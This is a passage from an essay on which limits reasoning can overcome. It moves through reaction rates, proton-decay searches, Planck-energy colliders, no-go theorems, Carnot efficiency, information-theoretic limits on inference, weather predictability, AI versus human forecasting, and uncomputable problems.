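E is the energy barrier that molecules have to get over to react, T is the temperature, R is the gas constant, and A depends on the reaction. With a fairly typical barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole, warming a reaction from 25 to 35 °C about doubles its rate. A catalyst that lowers the barrier by 50 kilojoules per mole speeds the reaction up around 600 million times. So most reaction rates are soft limits, because finding a better catalyst is partly a matter of thought. But molecules in a liquid can't react faster than they drift together, and some enzymes, the catalysts in living cells, are already close to that limit.

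Engineers use Arrhenius's formula to shorten durability tests. They run a device hot, so that it wears out in weeks, and calculate how long it would last at its normal temperature. This works only if the same formula holds over the whole temperature range. RIKEN's *0℃付近で長寿命化する水の電気分解触媒* (2026) describes a case where it doesn't. Researchers at the Japanese institute cooled a manganese oxide catalyst that helps split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The catalyst broke down more and more slowly as the temperature fell towards 0 °C, but faster again below that, where the water was still liquid. Extrapolating from warmer tests would have wrongly predicted that it would last longest in the coldest water.

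Living things also have a limit on how fast they can grow, but the apparent minimum time may depend on the order of the steps. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* needs about 40 minutes to copy its DNA, yet in good conditions it divides every 20 minutes. It starts the next round of copying before the last one has finished, so each daughter cell inherits DNA that is already partly copied. Someone who knew only the copying time would have put the minimum time between divisions at 40 minutes, twice the real value.

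### Waiting for a proton to decay

Grand unified theories treat the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces as forms of a single force. Most of them predict that protons eventually decay, though no one has seen this happen. The average lifetime of a proton must be vastly longer than the age of the universe. But decay is random, so physicists can watch an enormous number of protons for a few years instead of waiting for one to decay. They have been doing this since 1996 at Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tonnes of purified water in a Japanese mine.

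A kiloton (1,000 tonnes) of water holds about 3.3 × 10^32 protons. If their mean lifetime is 10^35 years, the number of decays to expect in a year is

3.3 × 10^32 ÷ 10^35 = 0.0033

or one every 300 years. To expect ten decays in one year, physicists would need about 3,000 kilotons. That is three million tonnes of water, enough to fill a cube 144 metres on each side. With the 27 kilotons that Super-Kamiokande can use, they would have to wait about 110 years. Mass can replace time here, since a hundred tanks running for one year are as good as one tank running for a hundred. This experiment therefore has a price but hardly any time floor.

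Super-Kamiokande's results follow this arithmetic closely. In *Search for Proton Decay via p→e+π0 in a Large Water Cherenkov Detector*, Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues looked for protons turning into a positron (the electron's antiparticle) and a neutral pion, a short-lived particle. They found none and set a minimum for the lifetime. The collaboration raised that minimum three times, in *Search for Proton Decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0* (2009, 2016 and 2020). Exposure in this table is the mass of water multiplied by the years of observation.

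| Year | Exposure (kiloton-years) | Minimum lifetime (years) | Minimum lifetime per kiloton-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.5 | 1.6 × 10^33 | 6.3 × 10^31 |
| 2009 | 140.9 | 8.2 × 10^33 | 5.8 × 10^31 |
| 2016 | 306 | 1.6 × 10^34 | 5.2 × 10^31 |
| 2020 | 450 | 2.4 × 10^34 | 5.3 × 10^31 |

The last column hardly changes in 22 years, although the analysis improved a great deal. By 2016 the team had almost halved the background, the ordinary events that look like decays. By 2020 it could also use water nearer the walls of the tank. Including that water when reanalysing the old recordings added 78 kiloton-years, about a sixth of the total, without new water or waiting. Thinking also helps physicists decide what to look for. A theoretical study suggested that protons might decay into two pions about as often as into one, and *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0π0 and p→μ+π0π0* (2026) checked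 401 kiloton-years of records for such decays. It found one candidate for each of the two decay types, no more than the background would produce.

These gains are limited because the tank holds only 50 kilotons, however well people analyse the data. A better material wouldn't help much either, because even pure hydrogen has only 1.8 times as many protons per tonne as water.

Mass multiplied by time still has to be large enough, but the time could already have passed if an old mineral served as the detector. In 2024 the physicist Sebastian Baum and colleagues proposed looking for the tracks of decaying protons in olivine, a common mineral, from deep inside the Moon. A 100-gram piece that is a billion years old has an exposure of 100 kiloton-years, nearly four times what Super-Kamiokande had in 1998. The idea may well fail, because somebody would have to drill for the olivine and then find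 perhaps a handful of microscopic tracks.

### A collider 2,500 light years round

A collider that could reach the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10^16 teraelectronvolts (TeV), would be far more expensive. At that energy, gravity between colliding particles should be about as strong as the other forces, so collisions could show how gravity fits with quantum mechanics. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva has a ring 26.7 km round, and its designers planned for collisions of 14 TeV. At a given magnetic field, the size of the ring grows in proportion to the energy. If we ignore the energy that particles lose as radiation, a Planck-energy version would need a circumference of

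26.7 km × (1.22 × 10^16 ÷ 14) = 2.3 × 10^16 km

or about 2,500 light years. A proton would take 2,500 years to go round once.

The Planck energy is about two billion joules, roughly the energy in a car's tank of petrol. *Potential and Issues for Future Accelerators and Ultimate Colliders* (2018) calculates that the LHC's beams carried a third of that in 2017, but spread over some 600 trillion protons. In *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?*, Casher and Nussinov identify the bottleneck as focusing the Planck energy on a single proton.

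The figure of 2,500 light years is a soft limit, because it assumes magnets only as strong as the LHC's. *Colliders or Bust* (2022) considers the strongest possible fields, about half a billion times stronger, beyond which empty space breaks down into particles. A Planck-energy collider would then be about 10^10 metres in size, which would fit easily inside the Earth's orbit. But nobody could build such magnets from ordinary matter. Lacki (2015), in *SETI at Planck Energy*, notes that atoms deform in much weaker fields, and that a collider limited to those would be several thousand times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

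Lacki, an astronomer who wanted to know whether telescopes could spot alien colliders, also considers other obstacles. So much magnetic energy in one place tends to collapse into a black hole, and in a spherical machine this would happen before the particles reached a tenth of the Planck energy. Radiation losses would stop them at about one hundred-thousandth of the Planck energy. He suggests possible ways around both problems, such as launching the whole accelerating region at nearly the speed of light, and concludes that no known law forbids reaching the Planck energy.

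The energy requirement may be a worse problem. Lacki estimates that only one proton collision in 10^41 would show any Planck-scale physics. Producing a single such event would use about as much energy as is contained in the mass of a hundred Suns, which the Sun would take around 800 trillion years to give off at its present brightness. Colliding neutrinos might need only a tenth of the energy in the Moon's mass, or more than 30,000 years of the Sun's output, but neutrinos have no electric charge, so electric fields can't accelerate them. The experiment is physically possible, but for any forecast about the coming centuries the limit is effectively hard.

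### Indirect routes to the same physics

A particle too heavy for a collider to produce can still change how often lighter particles undergo rare decays. *LHCb finds evidence for a one-in-10-billion B-meson decay* (Feldman, 2026) reports a measurement of one such decay at the LHC. The result constrains theories that propose new particles.

Super-Kamiokande tests much higher energies by looking for proton decay. In grand unified theories, an extremely heavy particle causes the proton to decay, and the proton's lifetime grows with the fourth power of that particle's mass. The experiment's minimum lifetime of about 10^34 years tests masses up to roughly a thousandth of the Planck energy, hundreds of billions of times the LHC's energy. It has already ruled out the simplest of these theories. Because of the fourth power, testing a particle twice as heavy takes 16 times the exposure.

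Distance can also magnify a tiny effect. Some proposals for combining gravity with quantum mechanics imply that light of very high energy travels at a slightly different speed. In 2009 astronomers using NASA's Fermi telescope recorded a burst of gamma rays that had travelled for about seven billion years. A photon of very high energy arrived within about a second of the others, which ruled out the simplest form of the effect at its expected size. Planck-energy particles may also have formed naturally. Lacki mentions heavy relics of the early universe that could release them as they decay, though observations show that such relics must be rare if they exist at all.

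Physicists can use each of these routes to answer a question that already arises from some theory, and several of the routes can help them find out whether the forces unify. But the collider may be the only way to see whatever happens at the Planck energy, including things nobody has thought of.

### What does a no-go theorem prove?

Some claims of impossibility come with a proof. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem as an argument that certain physical assumptions can't all be true if a theory's predictions are right. At least one of them must then be false, but the theorem doesn't show which.

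When a no-go theorem seems to rule out a goal, people usually give up the goal. Dardashti (2021) argues in *No-Go Theorems* that this is often a mistake, because the theorem also depends on physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, and the framework of the proof. His main example is the attempt by physicists in the 1960s to combine the symmetries of space and time with the "internal" symmetries that relate one kind of particle to another. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved from five stated conditions that the two could exist side by side but never mix, and most of the field stopped trying to combine them.

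Between 1971 and 1974, three groups mixed them anyway. They had other aims, and their first papers didn't mention the theorem. Coleman and Mandula had assumed, without listing it as a condition, that symmetries form a structure called a Lie algebra. The three groups used a more general structure, the graded Lie algebra, which mathematicians had described in the mid-1950s. The mathematics needed to get round the theorem was therefore published about a decade before the theorem itself, and more reading might have saved several years. Getting past a no-go theorem shows only that nature could work in some way. The result in this case, supersymmetry, predicts a partner for every known particle, and no experiment has found one.

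People can also trust proofs too much. In 1932 John von Neumann claimed to have proved that no hidden variables, or unobserved properties of particles, could underlie quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that he had in effect assumed his conclusion. Physicists still treated the question as settled for about thirty years, until John Bell refuted the proof in 1966. Dardashti recommends reading a no-go theorem, at least at first, as a "go theorem", a list of what someone might change to reach the goal. This is good advice, though his examples are mostly theorems that people found ways around, and he doesn't count the ones that have held.

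The same thing happens with practical limits. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe found that a light microscope can't separate two objects closer together than

d = λ ÷ (2n sin θ)

where λ is the wavelength of the light, n describes how strongly the medium around the specimen bends light, and θ measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In practice the limit is 200 to 300 nanometres, according to *STED nanoscopy*, while a typical protein is only a few nanometres across. Electron microscopes get round this by using a much shorter wavelength, but they can't look inside living cells.

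In 1994 Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed a way to see details smaller than Abbe's limit with ordinary light. Biologists often label the molecules they want to see with a dye that glows when a laser shines on it. Two molecules closer together than Abbe's limit blur into one spot only if they glow at the same time. Hell and Wichmann added a second, ring-shaped laser beam that switches off the dye everywhere except at the centre of the first beam. The microscope then scans this tiny glowing centre across the specimen. *Dynamics of laser-induced tunable focusing in silicon* puts the resolution at about 20 nanometres in biological samples and 5 in diamond. Abbe's equation is still correct, as Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* points out, because the method doesn't make either beam less blurred.

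Samuel Earnshaw proved in 1842 that no arrangement of fixed magnets or electric charges can hold another one steady in mid-air. If the forces push it back when it drifts up or down, they must push it further away when it drifts in some sideways direction. But the theorem assumes that nothing in the arrangement responds to the movement, and levitation is possible when something does. Shanghai's airport train floats because sensors measure the gap beneath it and adjust its electromagnets many times a second. In 1997 the physicist Andre Geim and his colleagues levitated a live frog without sensors. A strong magnet makes the water in a frog weakly magnetic in the opposite direction, and the strength of this magnetism changes as the frog moves.

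### Why has nobody got round Carnot's limit?

A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. The French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that its efficiency has a ceiling, which in modern terms is

1 − T(cold) ÷ T(hot)

Between 800 and 300 kelvin, this is 62.5%. Two centuries of engineers have had strong reasons to beat it, and none has.

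Suppose someone built an engine that reached 70% efficiency. It would take in 100 joules of heat, do 70 joules of work and release 30 joules to the cold side. An ideal Carnot engine running backwards needs only 62.5 joules of work to take 37.5 joules from the cold side and return 100 to the hot side. If the two were connected, the hot side would be unchanged, the cold side would lose 7.5 joules, and 7.5 joules of work would be left over. A ship with such a machine could cross the ocean without fuel by cooling seawater. A single engine that exceeded the Carnot limit, whatever it was made of, would therefore break the second law of thermodynamics everywhere. Getting around Abbe's or Earnshaw's limit would not, because those limits depend on assumptions about how dyes or magnets behave, which an experimenter can change.

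Some laboratories have nevertheless reported engines that exceed the Carnot limit. *Squeezed thermal reservoirs as a resource for a nano-mechanical engine* (Klaers, Faelt and colleagues, 2017) describes a vibrating beam about a fiftieth of a millimetre long, driven by electrical noise that imitated heat at 9,500 and 10,000 kelvin. Carnot's formula gives a maximum efficiency of 5% for those temperatures, and the beam reached 10.6%. But the hotter noise was "squeezed", meaning that, unlike ordinary heat, it was weaker than normal in one part of the vibration and stronger in another. The team didn't count the energy needed to make the squeezed noise, and the engine still obeyed a version of Carnot's limit that allows for squeezing.

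*Correlated quantum machines beyond the standard second law* (Aguilar and Lutz, 2024) reports that a microscopic engine can also exceed Carnot's limit by using up correlations (statistical links) between its parts and their surroundings. In the paper's simulation, the engine falls back to ordinary performance as the correlations run out. The paper describes this as extending the second law to cases it didn't cover, not as violating it. *The role of quantum information in thermodynamics* (2015) compares squeezed engines with a car, which also falls outside Carnot's assumptions because it burns fuel. That comparison seems right, because these engines have an extra source of work that somebody has to supply. Changing Abbe's assumptions, by contrast, gave biologists the sharper pictures they wanted. Landauer's bound rests on the second law too, and proposals to erase bits with less energy by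 using squeezed heat leave out the work needed to supply that heat.

The physicist Hossenfelder argues in *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) that nobody can ever establish what is ultimately possible in physics. She may be right, since the second law of thermodynamics could turn out to be false, but people who plan research don't need certainty. The second law, whose failure would let ships run on heat drawn from seawater, deserves much more confidence than a limit that depends on how a dye glows.

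Even Carnot's limit applies only to a particular method, the heat engine. Burning hydrogen to run a heat engine is one way to get electricity from it. A fuel cell is another, and Carnot's formula doesn't apply to it because it turns chemical energy into electricity without making heat first. The second law still limits the fuel cell's output at room temperature to about 83% of the energy that burning the hydrogen would release.

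## What can no amount of reasoning get out of the data?

Suppose a speed camera's photograph of a car is so blurred that any of eight number plates would have produced exactly the same image. No program can work out from the image alone which of the eight was on the car. It could draw a sharp picture of one of them, but it would be guessing.

The general rule is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let X be the fact someone wants to know, Y the data, and Z anything they work out from the data. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only by way of Y, then

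I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Analysis can keep or lose the information that data contain about the world, but it can't add any. Someone who has both the data and the results of the analysis knows at least as much about the world as someone who has only the results. But anyone with the data could do the analysis, so having both is no better than having the data alone. This limit is hard because it holds no matter who does the analysis or how long they spend on it.

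### What the inequality leaves open

Suppose the blurred car is red, and the national register lists only one of the eight plates as belonging to a red car. The police now know the plate, but this doesn't break the rule, because the register is data too. Prior knowledge also counts as information, and an expert brings a lot of it to any new measurement. AlphaFold similarly uses what it learned from known proteins to predict the structure of each new one.

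The inequality also doesn't show how close current analysis comes to the limit. Most data sets are probably far from fully used. In 2007, for example, Duncan Lorimer and his colleagues found a burst of radio waves a few thousandths of a second long in archived recordings that an Australian telescope had made in 2001. It was the first known fast radio burst, and astronomers have since found many more.

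Reasoning can also get past the limits of the existing data by choosing a new measurement. Some information in the data takes too much computing to extract, so failing to learn something from a data set doesn't show that the information is missing. To show that it's missing, someone has to prove that different answers would have produced the same data, or very nearly the same. Such proofs exist for some questions.

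### Which of two things causes the other?

Suppose doctors measure a hormone and blood pressure in many people, and put both on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The correlation is 0.6. Perhaps the hormone raises blood pressure:

pressure = 0.6 × hormone + noise

Or perhaps high blood pressure raises the hormone:

hormone = 0.6 × pressure + noise

In each equation the noise has a variance of 0.64 and is independent of the cause. If everything follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), the two equations produce the same distribution of data. The averages, variances and correlation describe a Gaussian distribution completely, so nothing else in the data could reveal the direction. Data from a billion more patients would help estimate the 0.6 more precisely but would give no information about which variable is the cause.

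An experiment settles it quickly. If doctors raise the hormone by two standard deviations and it does affect blood pressure, blood pressure will rise by an average of 1.2 standard deviations. If the effect runs the other way, blood pressure won't change. A few dozen volunteers would be enough to see the difference. (If blood pressure doesn't change, some unmeasured third factor might be driving both, and ruling that out would take another experiment in which doctors change the blood pressure.)

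When the noise isn't Gaussian, even passive data may be enough to tell cause from effect, as Shohei Shimizu and his colleagues showed in 2006. For example, let X be the roll of one die and Y the total after adding a second die. In a long list of such pairs, Y minus X is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, whatever X was, which fits the idea that Y is X plus independent noise. But X can't be a multiple of Y plus independent noise. When Y is 12, X is always 6, but when Y is 7, X can be anything from 1 to 6. The noise would have to be fixed in the first case and vary in the second, so it would depend on Y, and X must be the cause.

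This method assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that no hidden factor affects both quantities. It also works poorly when the noise is nearly Gaussian, which is often the case in nature because the sum of many small influences tends towards a bell curve.

A third variable can reveal the direction of causation even when everything is Gaussian. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. Parents pass on their genes more or less at random, so a gene variant that raises HDL works like a randomized experiment. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and his colleagues studied such a variant. If HDL itself protected people, carriers should have had about 13% less risk of a heart attack, but they had nearly the same risk as everyone else. The proof about two Gaussian variables still holds, but it doesn't apply here because the gene variant is a third variable.

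### Only one sky

Cosmologists can't experiment on the early universe, and they have only one universe to observe. The cosmic microwave background, light left over from the universe's hot beginning, is very slightly warmer in some directions than in others. Theories treat our sky as one random draw from many possible skies, so they predict the average strength of these variations at each angular size, but not where the warm patches will be.

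Astronomers label these sizes with a number ℓ, which is small for broad patterns and large for fine ones. For each ℓ the pattern consists of 2ℓ + 1 independent numbers, which the usual theories treat as draws from the same Gaussian distribution. To estimate its variance, astronomers average the squares of the numbers. If the true variance is 1, each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the average of n squares has a variance of 2/n. The relative uncertainty is therefore

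√(2 ÷ (2ℓ + 1))

The quadrupole, the broad pattern with ℓ = 2, has only five numbers, so the uncertainty is √(2/5), or about 63%. Even a perfect telescope wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, which cosmologists call cosmic variance. It is much smaller for fine detail, about 3% at ℓ = 1,000. Together, the patterns up to ℓ = 2,000 give about four million numbers, enough to test a theory's overall prediction to better than 0.1%.

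The 63% uncertainty is frustrating because the quadrupole looks oddly weak. The European satellite Planck found it a little over a fifth as strong as standard theory predicts. If the fluctuations are Gaussian, the chance of a value that low is about one in twenty. The low value could be a coincidence or a clue to new physics, and measuring the same five numbers again won't show which.

There may be a partial way around the 63% limit, which applies when cosmologists estimate the theoretical average from a map of our own sky alone. In 1997 Marc Kamionkowski and Abraham Loeb pointed out that electrons in distant clusters of galaxies scatter the background light and polarise it (make its waves vibrate more in one direction than others). The amount of polarisation depends on the quadrupole at the cluster, so astronomers could use it to learn something about the sky as seen from there. However,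 the signal is extremely faint, and the distant skies partly overlap with ours.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Weather forecasters can keep improving their measurements, but chaos may make the improvements nearly useless. In simple kinds of chaos, errors double at a fixed rate. In one of the first computer models of the atmosphere, in 1966, they doubled every five days. At that rate, cutting the starting errors a thousandfold, or about ten halvings, would extend forecasts by about fifty days, and a second such cut would add fifty more.

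In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave an argument for a fixed horizon. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in the smallest eddies spoils the forecast for eddies twice as wide, then for eddies twice as wide again, until it reaches whole storm systems. In the kind of turbulence that sets the limit, each halving of the width cuts the time for a step to about 63%. If the last and slowest step takes five days, then an error that starts at the tiniest scale will spoil the whole forecast after

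5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days

The five days is only an illustrative figure, but the sum is finite whatever figure is used. If forecasters measured everything down to a thousandth of the width of the largest systems, perfect knowledge of everything smaller would extend the forecast by only about three hours. So Carl Shulman's guess that an economy a trillion times larger might add a week or so to local forecasts could be too high.

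Lorenz later acknowledged that his model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere. Fuller models give somewhat longer estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted, around 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. According to Physics World, researchers in Miami put the maximum at about 129 days. Estimates from people who accept that there is a limit therefore still differ by a factor of nearly ten.

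Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used weather that had already happened to test the two-week limit on forecasts. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on past weather to make forecasts. For each date they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error, and adjusted the starting values slightly to reduce it. They repeated this many times, gradually extending the forecast. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% every time. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33.

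But they tuned the starting conditions using information about the later weather, which a real forecaster would not have had. Vonich and Hakim claim only that there are starting conditions that would produce a good month-long forecast. Even that is uncertain, because the same adjustments helped much less in another model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, where they reduced the error on day four by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Much of the tuning had probably corrected GraphCast's own mistakes rather than errors in the measurements.

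A follow-up by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, made the result look weaker. They left the starting conditions alone and tuned GraphCast itself to each stretch of past weather. Over ten days this cut the error by 76%, nearly as much as the 79% from tuning the starting conditions. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers cut the error at day ten by 71%. Since either kind of tuning works, a good fit doesn't show that the forecast needed better starting conditions. When they accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, those changes alone cut GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%. They now say they are less sure that the month-long result shows a longer natural limit.

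Models of this kind also leave out the process that Lorenz was worried about. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that tiny errors don't grow explosively in them, because their training data omit the smallest and fastest motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time forecasts usefully for 9.3 days and shows no explosive error growth. In the version with one-hour steps, errors grow in a way much closer to what Lorenz expected, and the useful range falls to two days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a model to work out earlier weather from later weather, and its results were useful for up to 6.5 days into the past. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, so the network must have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

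Vonich and Hakim can reply that they matched real weather, which has small eddies, and that no starting condition should have worked if eddies ruin every forecast within two weeks. Their tuning was too flexible for this reply to be convincing. For now, Lorenz's argument is still a good reason to expect some limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, but nobody has established where that limit is.

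An earlier limit in weather forecasting turned out to be badly wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting from past records alone would take about 10^30 years of them. AI models now learn from about 40 years of records and beat the best physics-based models on many measures. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and expect the same weather to follow. Neural networks get more out of the same records because they learn how weather changes and can apply what happened in one region to another.

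The contents of the records still matter, however. The University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* describes a study in which neural networks couldn't forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data. Prior knowledge of physical laws can help there, since those laws apply to storms nobody has recorded.

### Are people already as good at forecasting as anyone can be?

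Elections and wars have no equations like the atmosphere's, so claims about the limits of political forecasting rest on judgement. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article from The Economist, raises the question of whether prediction has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. There must be some. Suppose that everything anyone could find out today gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning. The best possible forecast is then 70%, and its average squared error is

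0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

No forecaster can do better on average, however intelligent, without new information. Statisticians call this remainder irreducible error.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further and argued that trained people are already close to this floor. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought some other tasks, such as chess, were exceptions.

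By 2026 people could test this. The forecasting website Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AI systems took the top two places in the summer contest, the news agency AFP reported in October, the first win for an AI. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks such results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. A year earlier, De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that AI couldn't compete with the best people. He thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. For one question, his company's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board.

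*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same questions. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate test against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

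The tie is consistent with what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, since the bots didn't beat a trained team, but it is weak evidence that they were right. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the bots could have been six points better than the professionals or slightly more than six points worse. Also, anything that improves as fast as these bots did must match people at some point, whether or not it then stops improving. A tie that lasted for several years while AI kept improving at other things would be much better evidence.

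The reason they gave for their prediction looks more doubtful. De Neufville lists mistakes the bots still make, such as failing to open some web pages, misapplying probability and being overconfident. If the bots match the best people despite making avoidable mistakes, the best people can't be at the floor either. The best people might still be near it, since the mistakes may not reduce the bots' accuracy much.

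Prediction markets offer some support for Narayanan and Kapoor. In a pseudonymous post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench questions where forecasters were told the current market price. None of the 527 forecasters on the August leaderboard reliably beat the price. Perhaps market prices already reflect nearly everything anyone can know about these questions. But a market pools the knowledge of many traders, some of whom may use AI, so this result doesn't show that unaided people are near that limit.

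Both sides also have little evidence about other kinds of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI now equals or beats the best people at traditional forecasting questions, and asks how well it will do at conditional ones, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional questions are often about cause and effect. Each election has only one outcome, so more passive data may not reveal what would have happened under the other.

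### How much could a superintelligence learn from a few frames?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much a better mind could learn from little data. In his May 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the stars change brightness one at a time, and the changes turn out to be a message containing a few frames of video from another universe. People in the story have an average IQ of 140 and a long time to think about each frame, and they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. According to a later summary, the point is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. A huge team of physicists and cryptographers could supposedly deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames.

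Counting bits makes this sound plausible. An uncompressed colour image of a million pixels takes up 24 million bits, while the basic laws of physics fit on a few pages. Someone who expects the laws to be simple might need little evidence to identify them.

Critics, including the blogger titotal, object that a few frames can't determine the physics. Nearly all of those 24 million bits record where the apple, the grass and the clouds are. The only bits that help someone choose between two laws are the ones that would probably have differed under the other law. Two frames of a falling apple show how far it moved, but not whether it was speeding up. Three frames give an acceleration, but any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so testing whether it is constant takes a fourth. A clever viewer might learn more from the blur within a frame or the bend in a blade of grass, but only if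 they knew something about cameras or grass. No apple near the ground would show that gravity weakens with distance; for that, Newton compared falling objects with the Moon.

Near the ground, general relativity and Newton's theory differ by about one part in a billion. If each frame of a video fixed a falling apple's acceleration to one part in a thousand, the viewer would need a million times more precision to detect the difference. Random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of measurements, so this would take a million squared, or 10^12, frames. At 30 frames a second, that is about a thousand years of video of falling apples, assuming the camera has only random errors.

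This weakens Yudkowsky's numbers more than his general point. People overlook conclusions that their data already support, and a mind with good prior knowledge could narrow the possibilities very fast. But the people in his story use centuries of physics to interpret the message. That knowledge came from earlier measurements in their own universe, and it helps only as far as the other universe resembles theirs.

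### Does intelligence have an optimum?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, thinks there is a limit to how intelligent any mind can get. In posts that Noahpinion quotes, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He thinks clever people are close to the optimum, though not quite at it, and that they can get most of the benefit of machines' faster processing and better memory by using computers and notebooks.

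The data processing inequality makes this idea precise, at least for learning from data. No one can extract more than 100% of the relevant information the data contain. A reasoner who already extracts half of it can improve at most twofold, while one who extracts a thousandth can improve up to a thousandfold. Chollet's view depends on people already extracting close to all of it, and nobody has measured how much they extract.

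How close people come to the limit probably varies by task. A good planner can find one contaminated sample in a thousand with ten yes/no tests, which is the optimum. The people who thought weather records would need to cover 10^30 years were nowhere near an optimum. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, suspects that people have come close to the maximum in some narrow skills. He expects AI to far outdo the mathematician Terence Tao at mathematics, but thinks it may never be much better than a thoughtful person at deciding where to have lunch.

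Smith thinks machines could still change a great deal even if Chollet is right, partly because people can make more of them and because they can handle patterns too large for one mind. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language and made little progress. Neural networks then learned to write fluently without anyone finding such rules. Economics and turbulent air may have similar regularities, which Smith calls "cloud laws". Chollet would say that groups of people with computers could find these too. Smith answers that people in a group can share only what one of them can understand and explain to another. That seems a fair answer for language, but it is still a guess for turbulence or economics.

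Even a perfect reasoner would learn more if it had more data. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argues that the bottlenecks to superintelligence are largely outside the AI laboratory, but machines could help to collect data there too. Smith gives the example of refining rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another. Chinese companies have spent four decades learning small tricks for doing it cheaply, and much of that knowledge isn't written down anywhere. An American refinery could fit its plant and staff with sensors, have an AI system suggest small changes based on the recordings, and try them out. Many changes would fail, but each trial would add a fact that the recordings lacked. The number of changes the refinery could try in a day would then affect how fast it caught up more than the system's intelligence would.

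## Which questions are too hard to compute?

Some questions may take too many steps to answer even when all the data are available. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of Facebook's owner looking for a group of 300 members who are all friends with one another. The company knows who is friends with whom, and nobody could dispute a correct answer. But three billion members can form more than 10^2,200 different groups of 300, and nobody knows a method for such problems that is always much faster than trying every group.

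### Questions no program can answer

No general method can answer some kinds of question. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. Suppose somebody had such a program, H. They could use it to write another, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running for ever if the program stops and stopping if it runs for ever. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran for ever, which is impossible, so H can't exist.

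A material's spectral gap is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next level up, and it strongly affects how the material behaves when cold. Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no program can always work out, from the forces between neighbouring particles, whether a material has a gap. They designed imaginary materials whose lowest-energy state encodes the run of a computer program, so whether they have a gap depends on whether the program ever stops. A program that could always detect a gap would therefore also solve Turing's problem.

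Both limits are hard but narrower than they sound. Turing ruled out a single method that works for all programs, but it is easy to prove that many particular programs stop. The theorem about gaps concerns an infinitely large sheet of particles, but a computer could in principle calculate the gap of any finite sample. Extrapolating from small samples can still mislead, because some of the imaginary materials would seem to have no gap in every sample up to an enormous size and then suddenly have one.

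### Problems that provably take a long time

Other problems have a method that always works but takes too long. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved what is now called the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers with more time can solve problems that they can't solve with less. The proof resembles Turing's, but the problem is to determine whether a program stops within 2^n steps, where n is the length of its text, rather than whether it ever stops. Anyone can find out by running the program for that long, but a program that always found the answer much sooner could be used, as H was, to build a program for which its answer is wrong.

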